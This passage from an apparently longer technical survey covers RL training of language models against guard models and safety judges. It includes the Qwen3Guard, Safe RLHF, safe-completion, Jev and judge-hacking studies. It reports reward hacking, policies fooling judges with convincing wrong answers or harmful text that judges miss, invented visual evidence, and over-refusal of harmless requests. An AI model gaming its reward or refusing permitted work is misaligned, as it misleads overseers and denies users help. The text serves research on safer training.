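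Loss can also hide the problem. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter lets through any given text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it raises the loss per token (a word or part of one) by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

on a text of $n$ tokens. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of all texts about women. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 0.046, compared with about 3.4 to begin with, even though the model may now produce such texts a hundred times less often. A large increase in loss for one group is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one is not good evidence of its absence.

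### Exaggerated caution in a trained assistant

In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI developer, trained an assistant by reinforcement learning on human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a simple way to check whether a policy is exploiting its reward. The researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained the policy against one preference model and used the other only to score the results. The two preference models gave similar scores early in training, but later the one used for training gave higher scores. Larger preference models were more robust.

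This test needs no new human ratings but, like an ensemble, it misses errors that the models share. If the crowdworkers consistently preferred an evasive reply to a careful one, the two scores would stay close while the policy became more evasive.

Earlier versions of the assistant became evasive and gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. When a user tries to provoke a harmful reply, a model can score well on harmlessness just by refusing, and refusing is easier to learn than being useful. The researchers reduced the problem by training on more prompts about ordinary tasks.

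### A guard model as the only reward

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an experiment that trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, without any reward for helpfulness. The reward came from the team's own Qwen3Guard, a guard model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and that learned partly from labels written by other AI models. The training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a dataset in which some requests are plain and others are "jailbreaks", disguised to get past a model's safety training.

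The guard-only reward was 1 if the guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward added a score $w$ for helpfulness from a separate reward model, and penalised refusals:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, w) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, w) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ w & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The team measured safety with a large Qwen model and a guard model called WildGuard, to avoid testing the policy with the same guard used to train it. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. All figures in the table are percentages, and "thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

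| Model | Safe (Qwen judge) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Wins on general prompts | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Original, thinking | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
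| Guard-only, thinking | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid, thinking | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. Two judges not used in its training also rated it safe, so refusing was a legitimate way to meet the guard's standard and did not exploit errors in the guard.

Most of the test prompts deserve a refusal or at least a cautious reply, so the refusal rate alone overstates the damage. But refusing all 2,000 harmful prompts and no others would give a refusal rate of only 90.5%. If the published rates cover the whole test set, the guard-only policy must have refused at least 64% of the benign prompts when run without thinking and at least 49% when run with it.

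On general prompts, however, the model's win rate fell by only one or two percentage points, and its maths scores rose slightly. It had learned to refuse requests like those in WildJailbreak while still answering ordinary ones. A developer who checked only general benchmarks would have seen little wrong, even though the model would have refused many innocent questions that sounded dangerous.

The hybrid reward lowered refusals to about 5% or 6%, below the original model's rate. Most of the prompts were harmful, so the policy must usually have answered them in some other way, such as by offering a safe alternative. The WildGuard judge rated about 2% to 3% of the hybrid policies' responses unsafe, but the Qwen judge rated 13.5% unsafe without thinking and 16.6% with it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* emphasises the WildGuard result. It also concludes that the policy kept its general capability,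 though the policy's science score with thinking fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

The reward formula may partly explain why some unsafe responses remain. Suppose a policy can refuse and receive −5, or attempt an answer with a helpfulness score of 0. If the guard flags the attempt with probability $p$, its expected reward is $-10p$, which is higher than the reward for refusing whenever $p$ is below one half. With a helpfulness score of 5, the threshold rises to two thirds. These helpfulness scores are hypothetical, but any penalty on refusals makes risky attempts more attractive, and this formula penalises refusals even when refusing is the right response.

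### Refusals and invented evidence with images

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues studied a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions labelled as benign, risky or ambiguous. Their rewards were mostly hand-written rules rather than learned predictors, and they deliberately built an incentive to refuse into the first reward.

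This first reward used only the label and whether the model refused. On a risky question, a refusal earned 3 points and an answer lost 3. On a benign question, an answer earned 1.5 and a refusal lost 1.5. The policy sees the question and image but not the label, so it has to act on a guess. If it thinks a question is risky with probability $q$, refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$3q - 1.5(1-q) > -3q + 1.5(1-q),$$

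which means whenever $q$ is above one third. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 234 of the 649 were risky, or 36%. A policy that couldn't distinguish the two kinds at all would therefore earn more by refusing everything. Each word also cost 0.01 points. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes ten, refusing pays once $q$ exceeds about 23%.

For ambiguous questions, refusing earned 2 points and answering earned 0.5. The second reward favoured answering instead, and gave credit for sharing words with a reference answer. The third also gave credit for naming things that appear in the image, and penalised words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents. A large model then judged whether each response failed, for example by refusing needlessly or ignoring the question. The table shows the percentage of failures on a test set without ambiguous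 questions.

| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal behaviour only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus words from a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Plus words for the image's contents | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models failed less often under every reward, but size did not make up for a bad reward. With the first reward, the judge scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses below those the model gave before reinforcement learning. Including ambiguous questions in training and testing raised the smallest model's failure rate under the first reward to 48.1%.

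The third reward was meant to make models look at the image, but it raised the failure rate at every model size. A word-matching rule doesn't distinguish replies that use what the image shows from replies that only list objects, so a policy can earn the extra credit with a stock refusal that mentions, say, knives. Yao and colleagues also describe a policy that answered chart questions correctly but invented the visual evidence for its answers.

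They then replaced word matching with a large model that checks whether a reply's claims match the image. On chart questions, this lowered the failure rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information in the reward. That is plausible, but the comparison changed the task as well as the check, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reliability. A model also judged which replies failed, and its instructions listed several forms of excessive caution but not harmful answers, so the experiment is better evidence about over-refusal than about safety overall.

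### Why a cost model can penalise words

A learned cost model may give a high cost to a reply that a person would usually recognise as harmless, because the reply contains a word, such as "lock-picking", that predicts the harmful label. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, report this fault in Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* cost model, where a score above zero means harmful. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the model gave a score of 0.80 to a reply that said this wasn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. It gave 0.70 to a reply that refused to help with stealing government data and called the method "dangerous and unethical".

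If a cost model penalises a refusal for naming the danger it refuses to assist with, training pushes the policy to stop explaining its refusals. The reply with the lowest harm score is then one that avoids the subject completely.

Pandit and colleagues also measured the fault on 1,000 responses from a policy trained with *Safe RLHF*. The *Safe RLHF* cost model rated only 94 of them safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of those. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model rated 786 safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The *Safe RLHF* model therefore flagged at least 628 responses that the experts judged safe.

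*Safe RLHF* trains the policy to keep its average cost below a limit, yet the cost model flagged 906 of the policy's 1,000 responses. This result is extreme enough to deserve some caution. The test prompts, which include jailbreaks and role-play, may have differed greatly from the training prompts, or the researchers who ran this test may have used the score differently from its designers. They were also promoting a rival method. The individual examples are more convincing than the overall rate.

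Pandit and colleagues also blame the training objective. With $k$ responses to a prompt, the *Safe RLHF* cost model can learn from $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels. They argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push the cost of the less safe of two harmless responses above zero.

They call this flaw structural, but the two kinds of data don't contradict each other. For example, scores of −3, −2 and −1 rank three harmless responses while keeping all of them below zero. A misclassification needs a further cause, such as inconsistent rankings, too little training or a model that cannot fit both kinds of data. These causes are common enough to make the concern reasonable, but more comparisons don't necessarily make a cost model worse.

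Better training data can weaken the link between a word and the harmful label. Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on 2,500 labelled examples that included harmless replies with sensitive terms, such as "ethical hacking" in a lesson. Qwen3Guard's developers paired similar harmful and harmless prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". That pair stops a guard model from treating "make" as dangerous, but it doesn't stop the model from flagging harmless questions about bombs. Developers have to think of each misleading word and write harmless examples that contain it, which is hard for dialects and subjects they don't know.

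### Limits on cost and rewards for safe usefulness

*Safe RLHF* tried to reduce over-refusal by setting a limit on average cost, so that a policy already within the limit gains nothing by becoming more cautious. But this depends on the cost model being accurate. If it assigns a high cost to harmless replies about locks, those replies use up part of the limit, and the policy has to avoid them or offset them with lower-cost replies to other prompts.

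Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable weight in *Safe RLHF* with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Their policy maximises

$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0),$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. Exceeding the limit by $\varepsilon$ costs $\lambda\varepsilon$, and the most a policy can gain in return is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore keeps the excess as small as the developer likes, provided that training finds the best policy.

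In comparisons over 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained with *Safe RLHF* about 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The researchers changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparisons don't show which change helped. The word "certifiable" in the paper's title overstates what the method guarantees, because the limit covers only the average cost, as in *Safe RLHF*, and a harmful reply that the cost model misses doesn't count against it.

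OpenAI changed what counts as a good response to a risky request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that training a model to refuse makes it rely too much on the apparent intent of the request. OpenAI's o3 model, trained this way, gave full technical details for igniting a fireworks compound remotely when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

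Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the answer. One reward model gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, which falls with the severity of any breach of OpenAI's content policy. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A bare refusal earns little reward because $h$ is low, and a clearly harmful answer earns none because $s$ is zero. The policy can still score well on a dangerous request by clearly explaining its refusal or offering a safe alternative, because $h$ also counts these as help. OpenAI used this training in GPT-5.

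To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the answers. Safe-completion training improved safety on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and barely changed it on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, but the unsafe answers were generally less severe.

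The helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The rise partly reflects the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark by definition. Safety advice may be no more useful than a refusal to a person who asks for help with a crime.

The human evaluation is stronger evidence than OpenAI's automatic grading because the reviewers applied their own standards, without seeing the company's policy. They saw answers from both versions to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. However, OpenAI ran the whole evaluation itself.

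Safe-completion training directly addresses the incentive to say nothing, and its graded safety score lets a policy give general information where it would otherwise have refused. But multiplying helpfulness $h$ by safety $s$ can also reward a minor breach. Suppose a cautious answer scores $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, while a more detailed one scores $h = 1$ and $s = 0.6$. The detailed answer receives 0.6 and the cautious one 0.5, so training favours the breach. The method also doesn't remove errors from the safety score. If the reward model wrongly gives $s = 1$ to a detailed harmful answer, that answer can get the maximum reward, whereas training that rewarded only refusal on requests labelled as harmful would have given it no reward.

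## Where the remaining harm goes when a safety judge is the reward

Training against a safety reward that sometimes passes harmful answers could remove those answers or make them more common. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked for both outcomes in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, where they trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, against a commercial judge called Jev. Harm that Jev confidently passed became rarer when its probability of harm served as the reward, though more slowly than other harm in most runs. It became more common when the researchers reduced Jev's output to yes or no.

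### A judge with a confidence threshold

The company TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026. A developer sends Jev a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and it returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. It is cheap, at $0.042 per million input tokens (Tang and Zheng, 2026, *Typed Decision Models*). TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data, so outsiders can't check whose judgments of harm it learned from.

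Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether a response meaningfully helps to cause harm to people, property or society. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", Jev's confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Developers can save money by accepting a cheap judge's confident verdicts and sending only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. The researchers set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 human-labelled responses. A response with $p$ below 0.07 therefore passes without a second check.

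A harmful response that passes this way is a confident miss, meaning a false acceptance that the stronger judge cannot correct. But most of the training runs used no second judge, so in those runs the threshold did not affect the reward, and the researchers used it only to sort the responses afterwards.

### Confident misses before training

The researchers first tested Jev on WildGuardTest, a set of human-labelled responses. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Using a judge as the reward discourages harmless responses that it wrongly flags, but encourages harmful ones that it wrongly passes. All of Jev's confident errors were therefore of the kind that training could reinforce.

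Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses. But it would send 63% of all responses to the stronger judge, up from 19.4%, and so remove most of the saving.

Two open guard models did no better when they could also refer 19.4% of responses. Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard missed 33. Of the 30 that Jev missed, Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect overlaps of only $30 \times 29/267 \approx 3$ and $30 \times 33/267 \approx 4$. Some overlap is unsurprising because some harmful responses are hard for any model to recognise, and a few of the human labels may be wrong. Replacing Jev with another guard model would still leave many of the same responses undetected.

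The next version of Jev still had confident misses, 29 in total, and again no confident false alarms. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents, so developers can repeat this check after every update. But the check covers only a fixed set of responses, not the new ones a policy writes during training.

### The share and the amount of passed harm

During training, Lee and colleagues used two other models as reference judges to decide which responses were harmful. The main one was the guard model Qwen3Guard, and the second was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Neither affected the reward. Suppose a policy writes $N$ responses to harmful prompts, a reference judge calls $H$ of them harmful, and the training judge confidently passes $M$ of those. The researchers track two quantities:

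$$\text{share} = \frac{M}{H}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{M}{N} = \text{share} \times \frac{H}{N}.$$

The share of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes can rise while the amount of them falls, if harmful responses as a whole become rare quickly enough. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration", because the remaining harm collects where the judge misses it. If the amount rises significantly, they call it "escape". Only escape makes the policy more dangerous in absolute terms, and someone who looked at the share alone could mistake concentration for escape.

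The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, and the rest were borderline or ordinary. The reward for a response to a harmful prompt was $1-p$. On the other prompts, the reward rose as Jev's estimated probability that the response was a refusal fell, which discouraged the policy from refusing everything.

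The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for six of the Llama runs. All figures are percentages, and the first three numeric columns use Qwen3Guard as the reference.

| Reward for harmful prompts | Responses that are harmful | Share passed | Amount passed | Amount passed (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
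| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Jev's yes or no, run 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 |
| Jev's yes or no, run 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 8.8 → 0.4 | 3.1 → 55.2 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| WildGuard's probability, run 2 | 10.1 → 0.6 | 1.5 → 33.0 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

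In the first run, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell by 64% during training, from 148 to 54 per 10,000. Those that Jev flagged or was unsure about fell by 72%, from about 880 to 250. Because the passed responses fell by a smaller percentage, they made up a larger share of the harmful responses that remained.

The researchers did 11 training runs in all with Jev's probability as the reward, across both policies, two versions of Jev and several training settings. With Qwen3Guard as the reference, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The share rose in nine. With gpt-oss as the reference, the amount fell in ten.

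These runs are fairly short, the policies are small by current standards, and each main condition has only two runs per policy. The first 50 steps are part of training, so the comparison does not start from the original model. It also can't show what would happen after step 300. Concentration could be an early stage of escape if the policy later ran out of harm that Jev could detect.

### Why a yes-or-no reward might let harm escape

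In the yes-or-no runs, a response to a harmful prompt earned 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Nothing else changed, yet passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, both significant. This measure leaves out harmful responses with $p$ between 0.07 and 0.5, which also earned the full reward.

The training algorithm suggests a reason. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, compares the eight responses to the same prompt. It gives response $i$ the advantage

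$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose seven responses are refusals with $p = 0.01$, and the eighth is a harmful answer that Jev passes with $p = 0.05$. If the reward is $1 - p$, the refusals earn 0.99 and the harmful answer earns 0.95. The harmful answer's advantage is about −2.6, so training makes it less likely even though Jev misclassifies it. With a yes-or-no reward, all eight earn 1 and every advantage is zero, so training does not discourage the harmful answer.

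If an answer that Jev flags with $p = 0.98$ replaces one of the refusals, the group contains six refusals, one confident miss and one flagged answer. A yes-or-no reward gives the miss an advantage of 0.38, the same as each refusal. The probability reward also favours the miss, but gives it an advantage of only 0.27, compared with 0.40 for each refusal. The probability reward therefore helps only to the extent that Jev's misses score slightly worse than its correct passes. These groups are hypothetical, and Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

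Their own explanation is that yes-or-no rewards give a sparse but large signal. On Llama, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of groups with harmful prompts under the yes-or-no reward, and in 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Where rewards differed early in training, their standard deviation was about 0.41 under the yes-or-no reward and 0.06 under the probability reward. The sparseness fits the example above. The size is less convincing as a cause, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of the difference in size.

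Other runs give the explanation only partial support. Lee and colleagues replaced Jev on harmful prompts with yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Passed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. They never ran Jev's yes-or-no reward on Qwen, so the escape result comes from two runs of one policy. In a later analysis, the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points. Each run had fewer than 60 such harmful prompts in its first 50 steps, and there was no significant change on them when measured with gpt-oss.

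Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models to make fewer factual errors. They argue that a yes-or-no reward is harder to exploit because it gives no partial credit for changes of style. Their yes-or-no reward lowered the rate of false claims by 39.3% and barely changed performance on general instructions, whereas a continuous factuality score reduced that performance by 22.8%. *Echo-N1* (2025) likewise reports that discrete rewards delayed reward hacking in training for empathetic conversation. But in a small pilot on mathematics and coding, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) found that a yes-or-no verdict produced the smallest average gain of the forms it compared.

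The results are compatible if fine differences in the score carry different information in each case. Rounding them off removes something a policy can exploit when they reflect style, but removes the only signal against the harmful answers that pass when they reflect harm. A developer would have to find out which applies to a particular judge, and could start by comparing the scores of harmful responses it is known to have passed with those of harmless ones.

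### WildGuard as the judge

With WildGuard's probability as the reward, the two reference judges gave different results. By Qwen3Guard's labels, harmful responses almost disappeared, falling from 8.8% to 0.4% in the first run, and the rate of harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed was flat. By gpt-oss's labels, that rate more than doubled, from 0.95% to 2.01%. It also rose in the second run, but not significantly.

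Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late responses behind the rise as unsafe. This may be because the two guard models make similar mistakes, so a policy that learns to pass one also passes the other. Alternatively, gpt-oss may have flagged too many responses, and no person checked them. Results on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests with its own grader, give some support to gpt-oss's labels. The original model scored 0.018 for harmful compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained models scored 0.046 and 0.031.

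A probability reward is therefore no guarantee against escape. A developer who had monitored training with only Qwen3Guard would also have had no warning of a possible problem.

### Attack success, helpfulness and over-refusal

HarmBench measures how often a model carries out harmful requests. The yes-or-no runs lowered this rate from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only HarmBench would have missed the escape. But on StrongREJECT, both runs ended slightly worse than the original model (0.021 and 0.022, compared with 0.018). The table gives results at the end of training, in percent, with the two runs separated by a slash. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Helpfulness is how often gpt-oss preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on ordinary instructions, so the original scores 50 by definition.

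| Policy and reward | Harmful requests fulfilled | Helpfulness | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7 | 50 | 28.7 |
| Jev's probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 22.7 / 34.1 | 25.6 / 15.7 |
| Jev's yes or no | 16.3 / 16.7 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 9.0 / 24.0 |
| Jev's probability, with a second judge | 2.3 / 9.7 | 17.0 / 26.2 | 49.7 / 39.3 |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 59.4 / 53.2 | 42.8 / 22.9 |
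| WildGuard's probability | 4.0 / 6.3 | 40.3 / 45.2 | 59.1 / 19.6 |
| Qwen, original | 24.0 | 50 | 17.9 |
| Jev's probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 16.8 / 19.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 44.1 / 46.5 | 70.2 / 26.6 |

Using Jev's probability as the only reward made both policies much less helpful. On harmless prompts, a policy only had to avoid refusing to earn the reward, and it could do that with a short, poor answer. Llama's answers shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 and 283. The researchers then added Jev's helpfulness rating, scaled from 0 to 1, to the reward for harmless prompts. Llama's answers became better than the original model's while staying shorter, and Qwen recovered most of its lost helpfulness.

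Qwen still over-refused after training, rejecting up to 77% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard even though the reward penalised refusals on borderline prompts. The Qwen team saw a much more severe form of the same kind of failure when a guard model was the only reward, with the model refusing nearly all harmful-sounding requests.

Results also varied widely within a run. In the second Llama run with Jev's probability as the reward, the trained model fulfilled 1.3% of harmful requests at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. In one run with GPT-4o mini's verdicts, the trained model fulfilled 73% at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200. With only two runs per condition, the final scores are a poor basis for ranking the rewards unless the gap is large.

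### The human audit

Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs trained with Jev's probability as the reward. Sixty of these had been confidently passed by Jev but flagged by Qwen3Guard as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for only 13.3% of those sixty, with an uncertainty range of 5.0% to 23.3%. It was harmful for 11.1% of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe, the label used for the main measure. Lee and colleagues conclude that reference judges overstate the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

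The two annotators often disagreed ($\kappa = 0.21$, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the flagged passes, 33.3% were called harmful by at least one annotator, but no confident miss got that label from both. One designated annotator's view settled most disagreements, so the 13.3% figure depends heavily on that person's judgement.

The audit makes the training results less alarming, but also less certain. If about eight in nine of the responses counted as passed harm are harmless to a human reader, both the fall under the probability reward and the rise under the yes-or-no reward could mostly be changes in borderline text. The audit did not cover the yes-or-no runs or the early steps of any run, so nobody knows whether harm as people judge it changed in the same way.

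### Errors shared between judges

Altogether, the annotators' final labels marked ten of the confidently passed responses as harmful. GPT-4o mini, the stronger judge in the runs that used one, flagged none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both much more capable, each flagged only one, the same one. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that judges share a blind spot. But the annotators disagreed about all ten, so the models could also be right about some of them.

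GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the responses where Jev was uncertain. It caught eight of the nine whose final label was harmful and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o mini caught seven but flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones, which may be why over-refusal rose so much when its verdicts were added to the reward. A stronger second judge can therefore improve decisions on uncertain cases, but it can't correct harmful responses that Jev confidently passes and never sends to it, and it might miss those even if it received them.

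Larger studies of judges on other tasks also find shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and three language models assess essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers that people had already graded. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. The human grades are again part of the difficulty, because on criteria with several levels the judges agreed with one another more than with the graders. Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated conventions among the graders could produce this pattern.

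Adding more judges therefore helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges gives

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5,$$

which matches their estimate. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

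This matters for Lee and colleagues' measurements as well as for the reward. Harm that both Jev and the reference judge miss is not counted as passed harm, so it could grow without being noticed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same distortion in tests of accuracy, where a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The paper recommends calibrating every judge against known answers.

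In the audit, the annotators also labelled 98 responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had passed. Lee and colleagues estimate from these that only 0.1% of such responses are harmful. But nearly all responses fall into this group, so the group might contain as much harm as the flagged passes do. The estimate appears to rest on two harmful responses, which is too few to tell whether the group does.

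### Judge accuracy and the gap between policy and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studies what determines how badly a policy fools a fixed judge. It uses school mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong, so the labels are not in dispute. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO. The reward was the probability that a language model judge gave to the solution being correct, without seeing the right answer. For each pairing of policy and judge, Wang set a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted.

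The table shows results for the smaller policy with five of the judges. Judge accuracy is the chance that the judge initially scores a correct answer above a wrong one. Policy accuracy is measured on new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Judge accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.0% | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 84.4% | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
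| Qwen, 7 billion | 88.5% | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 84.2% | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 82.9% | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |

Most of the wrong answers Wang examined that the judges had accepted were fluent solutions with a faulty plan or an arithmetic slip, rather than strange tricks. As a control, he rewarded the policies for correct answers instead. The larger policy improved by 5.4 percentage points, which it had not done with any judge. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even with this reward, so its lack of progress under the judges is not evidence against them, but the rise in accepted wrong answers still is.

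According to one theory, the more a judge's ability exceeds the policy's, the better it resists exploitation. Wang compared the small policy under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the larger policy under the 7-billion one. The first pairing has the wider gap, so its judge should have resisted for at least as long, but its rate of rejecting wrong answers halved 3.5 times sooner. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, more accurate judges ended up less badly fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the ability gap was only −0.30, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

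Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the policies they assess. Size alone was also a poor predictor of how often a judge would accept wrong answers, as the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters came to accept from 47% to 89% of those the small policy gave.

In Lee and colleagues' terms, these policies escaped, even though the reward was a probability. The tasks may explain the difference from the Jev runs. A policy that faces a harmful request can satisfy the judge by refusing, which is easy to learn and harmless. A policy that can't solve a problem has no such option, so its next best way to earn reward is to give a convincing wrong answer. If so, the fall in passed harm under Jev depended partly on the option to refuse, and might not carry over to tasks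 where the policy has to do something useful to earn any reward.

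## Searching for the best output that passes a harm filter

A system can combine a learned harm filter with best-of-n, as in the 100,000-plan example. A policy that isn't trained against the filter can't adapt to the filter's errors the way the Road Runner agent did. But the search can still select a harmful output that the filter wrongly accepted.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make false acceptances as rare as possible on a simple task. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth. The new sentence must not describe anyone being injured or an existing injury getting worse. The choice of injury was arbitrary, but the researchers wanted a category that non-experts could label easily and nobody could define with a formula.

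A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, generates sentences. A much smaller classifier, trained on about 166,000 human-labelled examples, estimates the probability that each sentence describes an injury. The system keeps generating sentences until one passes the classifier.

To choose the threshold, the researchers asked contractors to compare pairs of sentences for quality, then picked the lowest threshold that barely reduced the quality of the accepted sentences. At this threshold, the classifier rejected any sentence to which it assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet contractors preferred the filtered system's sentences to the unfiltered model's 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A story can continue in many ways, so a false alarm matters little. It matters more in a chatbot,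 where it can leave a user's question unanswered.

In a test on 100,033 new examples, the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that filtering reduced the rate of injurious sentences from 2.4% to about 0.003%, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.007%.

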